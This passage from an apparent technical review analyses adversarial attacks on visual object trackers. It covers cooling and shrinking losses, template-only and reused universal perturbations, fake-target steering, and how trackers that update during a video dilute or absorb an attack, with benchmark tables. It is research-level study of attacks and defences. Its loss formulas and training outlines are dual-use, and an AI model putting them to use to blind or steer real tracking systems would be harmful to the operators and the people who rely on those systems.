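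### The cooling and shrinking losses

Both losses look only at "hot" positions, those where the clean tracker's probability of "target" exceeds a threshold. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be the tracker's scores for "object" and "background" at such a position under attack, and R_w and R_h its predicted offsets for width and height. Averaged over the batch, the losses are

cooling: L_C = max(f⁺ − f⁻, −5)

shrinking: L_S = max(R_w, −5) + max(R_h, −5)

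and the generator minimises 0.1·L_C + 1·L_S + 500·L₂, where L₂ is the penalty on the size of the change.

The tracker converts the two scores into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(f⁺−f⁻)), so a difference of −5 gives the true target a probability of 0.7%. The floor of −5 stops the loss from rewarding any further decrease, which would only make the perturbation more visible. Because the offsets are logarithms, R_w = −5 would turn an anchor 64 pixels wide into a box less than half a pixel wide. In practice, boxes do not shrink this much in one frame, partly because many trackers penalise sudden changes in size.

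Unlike Chen's confidence loss, which lowers the scores of the top boxes and raises those of the middle-ranked ones, cooling only lowers scores. In the example with two features, the template (3, 1) gives the target a score of 10 and the look-alike a score of 6. If an attack halves the template features to (1.5, 0.5), the scores become 5 and 3, and the tracker still picks the target. Cooling causes a failure only if the target's score falls below that of some other position, and no term in the loss raises that other score.

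Shrinking the box also shrinks the next search region, because the tracker sizes each region in proportion to the box in the previous frame. If the box loses 5% of its width in every frame, it is at 36% of its original width after 20 frames, and a search region that was four target widths across has shrunk to about 1.4 target widths. The region then holds little besides the target, and a modest movement takes the target out of it.

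### Template, search region or both

Yan and colleagues attacked the template alone, the search regions alone, and both. The template-only attack was clearly weaker than the search-only attack. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024), a later paper on defences, repeats the comparison. On VOT2018, it reports an expected average overlap of 0.123 under the template-only attack and 0.069 under an attack on search regions, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

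The template-only attack cut the success score on OTB100 from a clean 0.696 to 0.527, a loss of 24%, compared with 64% for Chen's per-video optimisation and 7% for his random noise. On LaSOT it left a score of 0.393. The missing bound makes the comparison with Chen loose, since penalising the change more heavily weakens the attack. Another template-only attack in the 2024 results left 0.467 on OTB100, also far from Chen's figure.

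The search-region version has several advantages. Its generator receives the image the tracker is about to process and can fit the perturbation to it, while the template generator has to fool the tracker on future frames. The search-region generator can also change far more values. A template holds 48,387 colour values, which the attacker sets once, while a 255×255 search region holds 195,075, or about 117 million over a 600-frame video. If the tracker recovers in one frame, the search-region attacker can try again in the next.

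The shrinking loss made the template attack less effective. A plausible reason is that a single perturbation, kept small by the penalty, has to both lower scores and narrow boxes across the whole video. The two aims also conflict to some degree, because shrinking acts on the boxes at hot positions, which the tracker no longer uses if cooling succeeds. In a search-region attack, cooling may fail in only some frames, and shrinking can do its damage in those.

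When Yan and colleagues attacked both the template and the search regions, they used their search-region generator for both rather than combining it with their template generator. The result therefore does not show what a perturbation trained for the template would add to an attack on the search regions.

The restarts on VOT2018 also make template-only attacks harder. *Efficient universal shuffle attack for visual object tracking* (2022), which proposes a single perturbation for all search regions, reports that Chen's one-shot attack stopped working once the tracker had taken a new template. An attacker could use a generator to alter the new template quickly, since *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* reports taking under 3 milliseconds per template, but the attack would then alter more than one frame per video. A VOT2018 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker altered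 the templates after each restart.

### Only Once Attack

According to its abstract, *Only Once Attack* (2023), published in *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology*, also uses a U-Net, which it trains with the tracker frozen. It targets Siamese trackers and perturbs only the initial template. Its two losses are based on minimum score and minimum IoU (intersection over union, or overlap).

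The abstract gives no formulas for the losses, and their names fit two designs. The losses may lower the target's score and the overlap between the predicted box and the target. Or they may select the candidate with the lowest score or the least overlap with the target, and raise its score until the tracker picks it. Chen and colleagues took the second approach in their 2021 generator for search regions, which raises the scores of anchors in the corner of the map, as far from the target as possible. They found that corner using generalised IoU, which falls toward −1 for very distant boxes. Ordinary IoU is 0 for every box that does not touch the target, so it can't distinguish nearby boxes from distant ones.

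The choice matters more when attacking a template than when attacking a search region. Chen's 2020 attack avoided the farthest boxes because of the window. A per-frame attacker can compute a new perturbation to overcome the window in each image, but a single template perturbation has to overcome it in every frame, or at least often enough for the box to drift.

The abstract reports "the maximum drop of 68.7%" and a better effect than competing attacks with the fewest attacked frames. It does not name the tracker, benchmark or score behind the figure, or state whether it is a relative loss or a number of percentage points. The difference is large:

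| Reading of 68.7% | Comparable maximum in Chen's 2020 results |
|---|---|
| Relative loss | 75.7% (SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, precision on LaSOT) |
| Percentage points | 59.8 points (SiamRPN, precision on OTB100) |

If the reported maximum is a relative loss, per-video optimisation had already exceeded it three years earlier. If it is a drop in points, it is larger than any Chen reported for a template-only attack. Either way, it is far larger than the 24% that the Cooling-Shrinking template attack achieved on OTB100. Loss functions aimed at Siamese candidates could explain part of that gap, but the comparison is uneven because the maximum is the most favourable of many results and the 24% is not.

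Yan and colleagues compared attacks within one design and found that search regions make a better target than the template. *Only Once Attack* (2023) doesn't refute that finding, because its abstract compares its attack with methods it doesn't name. It does claim that a template generator can be much stronger than the one Yan and colleagues used.

### Steering a tracker with one fixed perturbation

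The same paper describes a targeted attack that combines two basic attacks, a location offset and a direction offset, to move the tracker towards a fake target chosen by the user.

Because the template is fixed, such an attack can move the box in a chosen direction more easily than it can stop the box at a fake target. Suppose an altered template makes the best match fall eight search-region pixels to the right of the centre in every frame. The tracker centres its next crop on that match, so the box moves eight pixels to the right per frame, or 240 pixels per second at 30 frames per second. The box keeps moving after it reaches the fake target unless the altered template best matches the features there. The attacker can arrange such a match only for an object whose appearance is known when tracking starts.

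An attacker who can alter later frames has more freedom. Chen and colleagues' 2021 generator has eight output branches, which move the box left, right, up or down, or make it narrower, wider, shorter or taller. Each was trained to change the box by up to 16 pixels in one frame, and the attacker can switch branches to make the box follow a chosen path.

*A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) uses a template perturbation δ and a small patch p, both computed offline and identical for all videos. During tracking, the attacker adds δ to the template and adds p to each search region at the place where the attacker wants the tracker to go. The position of the patch determines the tracker's path, so the attacker needs access to every frame. Adding δ and p requires neither gradients nor a network, so the attack avoids the computation that a generator still needs.

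### Whether a template generator transfers

According to the abstract of *Only Once Attack*, its generator can be applied without retraining to discriminative trackers, which train a small classifier for the target during the video, and to transformer trackers. Running it against them is easy because a trained generator needs only an image, but the abstract gives no figures for how much it degrades their tracking.

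Evidence from search-region attacks suggests the damage may be much smaller. In 2021 Chen and colleagues took perturbations from generators trained against three related trackers and used them against all three. The table shows the share of precision each tracker lost on OTB100.

| Generator trained against | Used on SiamRPN | Used on SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | Used on SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
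| SiamRPN | 96.7% | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | 58.5% | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 37.0% | 25.5% | 88.5% |

All three are Siamese trackers that score anchors in the same way, and the attack altered every frame. Even so, a generator lost at least a third of its effect against a tracker it was not trained on, and in one case three quarters. A template-only attack alters less of the input, and a transformer tracker differs far more from SiamRPN than SiamRPN++ does.

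Yan and colleagues report that their attack deceives DaSiamRPN and a version of it that updates its template, as well as the discriminative tracker DiMP. They tested this only with altered search regions, so the results don't show whether their template perturbations transfer.

Training a generator is also harder against transformer trackers that predict a single box, since many attack losses need a list of candidates. Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*, generate such a list from the predicted box and compute the loss on it. They use it for a white-box attack on TransT-M, ROMTrack and MixFormer. In principle, the same loss could train a template generator directly against a transformer tracker, which would remove the need for transfer from a Siamese one.

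There seems to be no generator from 2025 or 2026 that perturbs the template in a single pass; the newer work perturbs search regions. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack drone-based transformer trackers that skip some of their layers to save computation. A small gate before each of these layers computes a number and runs the layer only if the number exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change near the threshold can switch the layer on or off. Their generator produces a new perturbation for each search region to flip these decisions, and leaves the template clean. They still cite *Only Once Attack* as their example of an earlier generator that alters only the template.

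Their trackers process template and search tokens together from the start, so an altered template could in principle disturb the gates in every frame, but Liang and colleagues did not test this. The 2026 first-frame attack on SAM 2 by Gebremedhin and colleagues went back to gradient steps for each video, which is reasonable when the attacker has the model's weights and needs to compute only one perturbation.

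## One perturbation reused on every later frame

Nakka and Salzmann trained a generator that, like a template generator, takes only the template as input. In their one-shot attack, the attacker adds the generator's output to every later search region, whereas a template attack changes only the template image.

The Cooling-Shrinking attack did far more damage when it perturbed the search regions than when it perturbed the template, but perturbing the search regions took one generator pass for every frame. Nakka and Salzmann wanted to do as much damage as the search-region version with as little computation as the template version.

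### Why one pattern can fit every search region

The tracker centres each search crop on its last predicted position, so a given place in the crop always corresponds to the same movement of the box. If the network identifies a pattern 32 pixels below the centre as the target, the tracker moves its box down by 32 pixels and centres the next crop there. The attacker adds the same pattern at the same place in the new crop, and the box moves down another 32 pixels. Within a few frames the real target is outside the crop, and the attacker has not had to look at any of those frames.

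The training loop produces a pattern that works in this way.

1. Pass the template of a training video through the generator to get a perturbation δ.
2. Crop N search regions from later frames, centred on the target's true position, and add the same δ to each.
3. Run the clean template and the altered search regions through the frozen tracker.
4. Add up three losses and adjust the generator's weights to reduce them.

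Because one δ has to serve all N regions, the generator cannot rely on details of any single frame.

The fooling loss reuses the cooling and shrinking terms from the earlier attack, with the same weights. The cooling term lowers the scores of the anchors on the target, and the shrinking term makes their boxes smaller.

The shift loss is new. It picks one anchor t away from the centre and makes the tracker prefer it:

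L_shift = 0.1 · (−ln H(t)) + ‖R(t) − r*‖₁

The first term raises H(t), the probability that t contains the target, and the second pulls the four offsets R(t) predicted at t towards preset values r*. In the untargeted attack, t is four steps directly below the centre of the 25×25 map, which is 32 pixels in the search region, or about half the width of a typical target. The values r* give a box of 64×64 pixels. The false box therefore looks like an object of ordinary size that has moved an ordinary distance, so the window and the penalty on size changes hardly suppress it.

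The generator's change to the search region is clipped to a bound ε of 8 or 16. A visibility loss then penalizes the clipped change by 500 times the squared difference between the clean and altered regions.

### Damage compared with a new perturbation for every frame

Generating δ takes 8 milliseconds, and the attack does this once per video. The Cooling-Shrinking generator takes 8 milliseconds for each search region, or 4,720 milliseconds for an average OTB100 video of 590 frames. The table gives the precision, in per cent, of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100 in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments.

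| Attack | Computation per video | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 91 | 91 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, template only | 3 ms | 80.9 | 79.3 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, every search region | 4,720 ms | 49.3 | 53.1 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, template and search regions | 4,720 ms | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Reused perturbation, fooling loss only | 8 ms | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| Reused perturbation, fooling and shift losses | 8 ms | 18.3 | 8.0 |

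With the fooling loss alone, the reused perturbation has nearly the same objective as the Cooling-Shrinking attack, which generates a new perturbation for every search region. It does 4.7 points less damage at ε = 8 and 1.8 points less at ε = 16, so reusing one perturbation weakens the attack only slightly. Adding the shift loss, which the Cooling-Shrinking attack lacks, causes a further drop of 36 to 47 points. Nakka and Salzmann did not train a per-frame generator with the shift loss, so their result that reuse beats a per-frame attack mainly reflects the difference in loss.

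Other per-frame attacks can also do better than the one in the table. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* lists the per-frame attack SPARK as cutting SiamRPN's precision on OTB100 to 6.4%, at 41.4 milliseconds per frame. Nakka and Salzmann's reused perturbation cut the same tracker's precision to 17% at ε = 16. The two attacks may not have used the same perturbation bound, so the comparison is only rough.

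To find out which terms matter, Nakka and Salzmann trained generators on parts of the loss, with ε = 8. SiamRPN++ had a precision of 66.5% when the generator was trained only to lower the probability of the real target, and 65.8% when it was trained only to raise the probability of the false box. Training for both brought precision down to 23.8%, and adding the terms that set the size of the boxes brought it to 18.3%. In the notation of the first section, one term lowers the target's score and the other raises the rival's, so both reduce the target's lead m_t, but either alone often fails to close it.

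The distance of the false box from the centre matters less. Precision stayed between 17.5% and 20.5% for distances of two to eight steps, but rose to 28.7% at ten steps because the window suppresses boxes that far out.

The results on other benchmarks were similar. On VOT2018 with ε = 16, SiamRPN++'s expected average overlap fell from 0.340 to 0.014, compared with 0.067 under the Cooling-Shrinking attack on search regions. The 1,669 restarts mentioned earlier came about once every 13 frames. Each restart gave the tracker a new template, but the perturbation computed from the original one still worked. On UAV123, a set of drone videos, precision was 13.9% under the reused perturbation and 50.4% under the Cooling-Shrinking attack on both inputs.

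### Long-term trackers

Reusing one perturbation saves the most computation against trackers built for long videos. When such a tracker's confidence drops, it searches a wider region with 11 times as many pixels as the normal one. A per-frame generator then has to process all of those pixels, while a precomputed perturbation only has to be added to them.

The wider search also makes the tracker harder to fool, because an attack that only lowers the target's score also lowers the tracker's confidence and triggers the search, which may recover the target. Nakka and Salzmann therefore wanted the false box to score above the tracker's confidence threshold of 0.8, so that the search region stays small. They tested this on VOT2018-LT with a long-term version of SiamRPN++. The F1 score combines how accurate the reported boxes are with how much of the target's time on screen they cover.

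| Attack, ε = 16 | F1 score | Tracker speed (frames per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 16.3 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, template only | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, every search region | 0.46 | 7.1 |
| Reused perturbation, fooling loss only | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| Reused perturbation, fooling and shift losses | 0.08 | 16.3 |

The tracker's speeds support this account. Three of the attacks roughly halved its speed, which suggests it was often searching the wide region. Under the full attack, it ran at normal speed while following the wrong thing.

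Unlike on OTB100, the template-only attack did more damage here than the attack on every search region. With an altered template, the tracker scores the whole wide crop using the wrong features, which may interfere with recovery more than altering the search region does. But the template-only attack's advantage disappears at ε = 8, where the scores are 0.47 and 0.48, and reverses on a long-term version of DaSiamRPN, so this is weak evidence.

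### Steering with twelve precomputed directions

To steer the tracker, the attacker gives the generator a second input, a template-sized mask that marks where the false box should appear. During training, the shift loss rewards a box at that place. Before tracking starts, the attacker runs the generator once for each of 12 directions, with a different mask each time, which takes about 96 milliseconds in total. In each frame, the attacker works out which way the box should move next and adds the perturbation whose direction is closest.

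Nakka and Salzmann tested two kinds of attacker's path with ε = 16. One moves three pixels horizontally and three vertically per frame. The other follows the target's true path at a fixed offset of 80 pixels (150 on VOT2018-LT) in each direction. The scores below are the percentage of frames in which the box centre lay within 20 pixels (50 on VOT2018-LT) of the attacker's path. The clean column gives SiamRPN++'s precision on the real target.

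| Benchmark | Clean | Diagonal path | Displaced path |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 91.0 | 53.7 | 45.6 |
| VOT2018 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| UAV123 | 81.3 | 45.2 | 39.9 |
| VOT2018-LT | 77.2 | 35.3 | about 25 |

The paper's text gives 30.9% for the displaced path on UAV123, but the four displacements in its table average 39.9%. A displaced path is more worrying because the box moves as a real object would, so an operator has less reason to suspect an attack.

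The steering is approximate because each perturbation pushes the box by a roughly fixed step in one of 12 directions, while following the diagonal path requires only about four pixels of movement per frame. The attacker therefore has to keep correcting, and the box weaves around the path instead of following it exactly.

### When the template stops mattering

In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, a later version of the same work, Nakka and Salzmann (2022) found that the perturbation hardly depends on the target. Their trained generator returned almost the same pattern whatever template it received. They therefore computed one perturbation from the first video of OTB100 and used it on every video in every benchmark.

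The single fixed perturbation also lowered the precision of trackers that the generator had not seen in training, such as SiamBAN and SiamCAR, two Siamese trackers that predict boxes without anchors. On OTB100 with ε = 8, it reduced SiamBAN's precision from 91.0% to 25.3%, compared with 25.4% for a perturbation computed for each video. SiamCAR's precision fell from 90.8% to 37.4% with the fixed perturbation and to 37.7% with the per-video one.

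This contradicts *SPARK*, the 2020 paper on the per-frame attack, which argued that such universal perturbations would often fail in tracking because each video has a different target. They may work because the pattern contains an object-like patch where the shift loss is meant to place the false box. The tracker is trained to give high scores to tracked objects of every kind, so templates of different objects presumably share some features, and a patch rich in those features can score well against all of them.

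If the perturbation does not depend on the template, the attacker no longer needs the first frame and can start the attack in the middle of a video, while the tracker is already running.

The fixed perturbation also barely slows the tracker. SiamCAR ran at 71.6 frames per second without an attack and at 15.6 under the Cooling-Shrinking attack on both inputs. Nakka and Salzmann found that the reused perturbation slowed the trackers they tested by one to five frames per second.

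The attack transfers to some trackers much better than to others. In the 2020 experiments, a generator trained on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 cut SiamMask's precision from 84.0% to 20.6%. Chen's template-only attack had left SiamMask at 65.0%, despite having full access to its weights and twice the perturbation bound. But the same generator barely affected SiamFC, whose precision went from 76.2% to 74.7%. Nakka and Salzmann suggest this is because SiamFC has a different feature network and no candidate boxes. All these tests used convolutional trackers, so they do not show how well a reused perturbation would work against the transformer trackers that have largely replaced them.

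*Efficient universal shuffle attack for visual object tracking* describes a way to compute a single perturbation without a generator. The attacker takes one gradient step per training video, repeats this for 50 random orders of the videos and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. With ε = 16, the attack reduced the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100 to 32.7%, whereas Nakka and Salzmann's attack reduced it to 8.0% at the same bound. Maximizing the loss lowers the confidence of all candidates and pushes the predicted offsets in one direction, but does not raise the score of a chosen false box.

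The same paper compares its attack with Chen's template-only attack on VOT2018, but the results leave it unclear how the restarts worked. Chen's attack raised SiamRPN++'s robustness score, the number of failures per 100 frames, from 0.243 to 1.157, or from about 52 failures in total to 247. An attack that ended at the first restart could add only about one failure for each of the 60 videos. The 195 extra failures suggest that the experiment also perturbed the later templates, perhaps with the old perturbation. If so, the attack became weaker after a restart but still worked.

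### A fixed template perturbation and a fake target

*A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* adds a fixed perturbation δ to the template and places a small fixed patch p in the search regions as a fake target. The attacked tracker is SiamFC++, an anchor-free successor to SiamFC that predicts a score, a box and an estimate of the box's quality at each position.

Training starts with δ and p at zero. Each step draws two frames from a random video, one for the template and one for the search region. The attacker adds δ to the template and p to the search region within 64 pixels of the real target, then computes the tracker's normal training loss as if the patch were the correct answer. The attacker updates δ and p with small gradient steps while keeping the tracker's weights fixed. The attack penalizes the size of both changes but sets no bound ε.

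An ablation on the GOT-10k validation videos shows how the two parts work together. The scores are average overlap with the real target and with the fake target's path.

| Altered input | Real target | Fake target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Template only | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Search regions only | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.84 |

The patch usually sits on background next to the target without covering the target. If the template is clean, the real target keeps its high score and the tracker stays on it. The template perturbation lowers that score and makes the template match the patch. Without the patch, the template perturbation reduces the tracker's overlap by a third but gives the tracker nothing else to follow.

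The attacker trained δ and p as a pair, so these rows do not prove that a fake target needs an altered template. In a separate baseline, an opaque patch pasted over the image worked with a clean template and reached an overlap of 0.78 with the fake path. Perturbing the template allows the patch to be translucent, which makes it less conspicuous.

On OTB100, precision on the real target fell from 86.1% to 9.2%, and precision on the fake path was 79.5%. On LaSOT, precision on the real target fell from 51.4% to 4.6%. Precision on the fake path was 60.5%, higher than on the real target before the attack, perhaps because the patch never turns, deforms or disappears behind anything. The speed stayed at 58 frames per second.

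In these tests the fake target moved beside the real one with a gap of two pixels. The overlap with it was just as high, at 0.845, when the fake target moved steadily away in a fixed direction.

The attack is easier to see than the others in this section, and the paper names visibility as the main limitation. Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, was 0.79 for the altered template and 0.56 for the area under the patch. A variant that puts most of the patch in the colour channels, to which the eye is less sensitive, raised similarity under the patch to 0.78 but lowered the overlap with the fake path to 0.68.

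The paper also compares its steering with Nakka and Salzmann's, listing their result on OTB100 as 69.2%. That is their VOT2018 figure, and they reported 53.7% on OTB100. The gap is therefore wider than the paper claims, though the trackers and paths differ.

### What reuse saves

Reusing the perturbation removes nearly all of the computation. Nakka and Salzmann's attacker needs 8 milliseconds of computation per video, or none if the perturbation is prepared in advance, and doesn't need gradients from the tracker during the attack. Training still requires the weights of a tracker, though not necessarily the one under attack.

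Reusing one perturbation does not reduce the access to the video stream that an attacker needs. The fake-target attack requires access to the template and every later frame.

The perturbation must also line up with the tracker's crop. In Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, the attacker adds δ to the crop after the tracker has resized it to 255×255 pixels. This is easy for an attacker inside the tracking software, but one who can alter only the camera's video must know the tracker's last predicted box to work out the position and scale of the next crop. If the perturbation lands 32 pixels too high, the false box lies at the centre of the crop and doesn't pull the tracker away from its last position.

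## Trackers that refresh their template or model during tracking

Most of the trackers in the experiments so far never change their template. This keeps them fast, but a target that turns round or moves into shadow looks less and less like its first-frame crop. Many other trackers therefore crop the target again in later frames and use the new crops to refresh their reference. An attacker who perturbs only the template leaves those frames clean, so a refresh can bring undamaged views of the target back into the reference. But the tracker takes each crop at its predicted position, so if the attack has already moved the predicted box off the target, the new crop shows another object or background.

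### What remains of the first frame

The simplest refresh is a running average of template features:

T_n = (1 − γ)·T_{n−1} + γ·φ(c_n)

Here c_n is the crop at the nth update and γ is the update rate. The tracker keeps no separate copy of the first template, whose weight after n updates is (1 − γ)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.01, the first template still has 37% of the weight after 100 updates. At 30 frames per second, 100 updates take about three seconds if the tracker updates in every frame. If it updates every 20 frames, they take 67 seconds, more than three times the length of an average OTB100 video. Some trackers replace this formula with a trained network such as UpdateNet, which *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* tests together with DaSiamRPN.

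Other trackers keep the first template unchanged and add a second. *High-Performance Transformer Tracking* (2022) describes TransT-M, a version of TransT that holds two templates by default. One is always the first-frame crop, which the paper calls "precise and reliable". The other is a later crop, which TransT-M replaces when an extra part of the network predicts that the current box overlaps the target by more than a set threshold. MixFormer similarly uses a score module, which Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe as two attention blocks and a three-layer perceptron, to score the current prediction. If the score is high, the crop can become the new online template. *TAPL* (2021), a paper on part-based tracking, describes another such tracker, which uses a separately trained classifier to predict whether the newest crop is reliable. All these trackers keep the first template in full,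 including any perturbation in it.

ROMTrack carries features from frame to frame instead of collecting new crops. It processes the template once on its own, as the "inherent" template, and once together with the search region, as the "hybrid" template. At each layer k it saves the hybrid template's features and feeds them back in at the next frame as variation tokens:

vt_{k,t} = ht_{k,t−1}

The search tokens then attend to the variation tokens, both versions of the template, and the search region. Both versions start from the first-frame crop, so ROMTrack also keeps the first frame in full. Later frames affect the reference only through the hybrid template's attention to the search region. ROMTrack therefore probably dilutes an altered template less than a tracker that adds new crops.

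ATOM and DiMP train a small classifier for the target while the video runs. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026) groups them with ToMP as trackers that update their target models with newly collected positive and negative samples. In outline, the tracker looks for the filter w that minimises

Σ_j α_j ‖w ∗ φ(c_j) − y_j‖² + λ‖w‖²

where c_j is a stored crop, y_j holds its labels (high on the target, low on the background), α_j is its weight and λ keeps the filter small. The altered first frame is one of these stored crops. In the public code for ATOM and DiMP, the first-frame samples keep a guaranteed minimum share of the total weight, so their influence shrinks but doesn't vanish. ATOM also has a separate part that estimates the box from the target's initial appearance, according to *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, and DiMP inherits this design. Retraining the classifier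 does nothing to correct an error there.

### Dilution and self-poisoning

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that a tracker with no updates is open to attack because its template is fixed. They also argued that trackers with updates, such as CREST, MDNet and ATOM, are even easier to attack, because the adversarial information makes their features drift and the wrong updates then ruin them. They did not test either claim on an updating tracker. One could just as easily argue that updates make a tracker harder to attack, since every clean crop reduces the share of the reference that the attacker controls.

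The two-feature example from the first section shows how both can happen. The target has features (3, 1), the look-alike has (1, 3), and the attack has moved the template to (2, 2.5). Suppose the tracker refreshes its template once by averaging it with one new crop.

| First-frame template | New crop | Average | Scores (target / look-alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | None | (2, 2.5) | 8.5 / 9.5 |
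| Altered | Target | (2.5, 1.75) | 9.25 / 7.75 |
| Altered | Look-alike | (1.5, 2.75) | 7.25 / 9.75 |
| Clean | Look-alike | (2, 2) | 8 / 8 |

Refreshing the template with a crop of the target undoes the attack, while refreshing it with a crop of the look-alike widens the look-alike's lead from 1 point to 2.5. In the last row there is no attack, but the tracker has stored one wrong crop by accident, and the clean first frame brings the score back to a tie. Trackers such as TransT-M keep their first template for this reason, but if that template is the altered one, keeping it preserves the attack. A tracker that discarded the first frame would lose the perturbation at the first good refresh, but would have no original template to correct a bad one.

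How much clean material does the tracker need? Let w be the share of the template that comes from clean crops of the target. The target's lead is 4 with a clean template and −1 with the altered one, so with the mixture it is

4w − (1 − w) = 5w − 1

which is positive once w exceeds one fifth. A running average with a rate of 0.01 passes that point at the 23rd update. After 100 clean updates the lead is about 2.2, more than half of what it was before the attack.

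These numbers assume that the tracker stays on the target for the first 22 updates, while its template still favours the look-alike. This may happen because no look-alike is in view, or because the window holds the box in place, as it could in the first section's example. If the look-alike comes into view after the 23rd update, the tracker has already recovered. If it comes earlier and the tracker switches to it, every later update stores the look-alike's features. After 100 such updates the target trails by 2.9 points, and the tracker would need 55 clean crops of the target to put it ahead again, which it is unlikely to get while following the wrong object.

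An attacker would therefore want the tracker to fail early, before the refresh has done much. Chen's optimiser is meant to cause early failure, since it works on the first frame, where the target and its surroundings look most like they do in the next few frames. The refresh is more likely to dilute an attack that causes slow drift.

### Why averaging overstates the dilution in attention trackers

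TransT-M keeps the features of its two templates separate instead of averaging them, and attention determines how much each search token takes from each template. In the two-feature example, suppose the stored templates are the altered one, (2, 2.5), and a clean crop, (3, 1), and the attention weights come from the softmax in the first section (with d = 2). The target matches the clean crop better, so 74% of its attention goes to that crop. The look-alike matches the altered template much better, and 92% of its attention goes to that template.

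As a simplification, we can treat the weighted average of the matches as a score, which gives the target 9.6 and the look-alike 9.2. The target leads by 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 when the tracker averages the templates. Attention gives the most weight to whichever template the look-alike matches best, and the altered template stays available for as long as the tracker stores it. Real trackers have many tokens and layers and may learn to discount such a match, so the example shows only that keeping a clean template beside an altered one does not necessarily halve the damage.

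### What a confidence threshold lets in

Trackers with a second template try to keep wrong crops out by accepting only confident predictions, but the attack may change the confidence too. In the example, the altered template gives the target a score of 8.5 and the look-alike 9.5. A tracker that accepts crops scoring above 9 on this template would reject the target, even in frames where the window keeps the box on it, and accept the look-alike.

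Predicted overlap has a related weakness. A network can predict high overlap for a box drawn tightly around the wrong object, so a high prediction is weak evidence that the tracker is following the right one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the network learned to predict overlap, particularly on whether its training included boxes around similar objects.

The effect of a confidence threshold depends on the attack. A loss that only lowers the target's score, like the cooling loss, may leave the tracker on the target but with low confidence. The threshold then blocks the refresh, and the altered template remains the only reference. A loss that raises a rival's score can produce a confident mistake, which passes the threshold and leads to self-poisoning. Some attacks will fall between the two, and the target will pass the threshold often enough for clean crops to accumulate.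 A strict threshold protects against wrong crops but slows dilution, so no single setting suits every attack.

### What happened when researchers attacked updating trackers

The only published results that seem to come from a template-only attack on updating trackers are in a 2022 paper by Nakka and Salzmann, who used the attack as a baseline for their own reused perturbation. They ran the template version of the Cooling-Shrinking attack, with ε = 8, against five trackers. DiMP and Ocean-online, which learns target filters in a similar way, update during the video. The other three keep their first template. The cells give the clean result and the result under attack, as precision in per cent for the first three benchmarks and as the number of restarts for VOT2018.

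| Tracker | Updates | OTB100 | LaSOT | UAV123 | VOT2018 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMP | Yes | 84.7 / 84.9 | 64.2 / 59.3 | 83.4 / 81.6 | 64 / 47 |
| Ocean-online | Yes | 88.4 / 84.3 | 58.7 / 51.6 | 78.8 / 72.3 | 47 / 124 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | No | 86.2 / 83.3 | 53.7 / 55.3 | 80.1 / 74.6 | 51 / 95 |
| SiamBAN | No | 91.0 / 79.3 | 59.4 / 44.4 | 78.8 / 67.0 | 69 / 126 |
| SiamCAR | No | 90.8 / 85.2 | 53.6 / 41.9 | 77.7 / 76.0 | 60 / 91 |

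DiMP was barely affected on OTB100 and UAV123, and on VOT2018 it restarted less often under attack than without. Ocean-online lost more precision than DiMP on all three benchmarks, but less than SiamBAN. On VOT2018 its restarts rose from 47 to 124, the largest relative increase of the five trackers, and its expected average overlap halved, from 0.374 to 0.189. These results do not support Chen's general claim that trackers that update are easier to attack, though Ocean-online's VOT2018 result is consistent with it.

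The ranking also depends on the metric. On LaSOT, DiMP lost 8% of its precision and Ocean-online 12%, compared with 25% for SiamBAN and 22% for SiamCAR. But DiMP lost 12% of its success score (from 0.569 to 0.501), more than Ocean-online's 8% or SiamBAN's 10%.

The table has several limitations. The perturbations came from a generator trained on SiamRPN++, so the attacker had no access to the trackers in the table. Even against SiamRPN++, the attack did far less damage than Chen's per-video optimisation, which nobody seems to have run on an updating tracker. On VOT2018, the attacker computed a new perturbation from the new template after every restart, so those figures include more than one altered frame per video.

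It is also unclear how well the Cooling-Shrinking attack fits DiMP. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues excluded DiMP from their tests of the attack because DiMP has no template and search region like those of Siamese trackers. Nakka and Salzmann did run the attack on DiMP, presumably by altering the crop from which DiMP builds its first classifier.

Besides updating its model, DiMP differs from a Siamese tracker by learning from the background. Suppose a classifier trains only on the altered first frame of our example, with a label of 1 for the altered target (2, 2.5) and 0 for the look-alike (1, 3). The weights that fit both are (6/7, −2/7). In a later clean frame, the target scores 16/7 and the look-alike scores 0, so the classifier chooses the target without any refresh, even though the same altered features made the correlation tracker choose the look-alike. This works only if the look-alike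 was visible in the first frame and the perturbation left its features unchanged. Still, learning from the background could explain some of DiMP's resistance without dilution.

### The evidence for self-poisoning

Nakka and Salzmann argue from a different experiment that updates can harm the tracker. Under their reused perturbation, DiMP's precision fell from 84.7% to 83.7% on OTB100, and from 64.2% to 47.5% on LaSOT, whose videos are much longer. (Their text gives the attacked LaSOT precision as 41.2%, which is the success score in their table.) Ocean-online's precision fell from 88.4% to 44.0% on OTB100 and from 58.7% to 14.3% on LaSOT. They conclude that once the tracker has drifted, online updates corrupt its filters, and that this is more noticeable in long videos.

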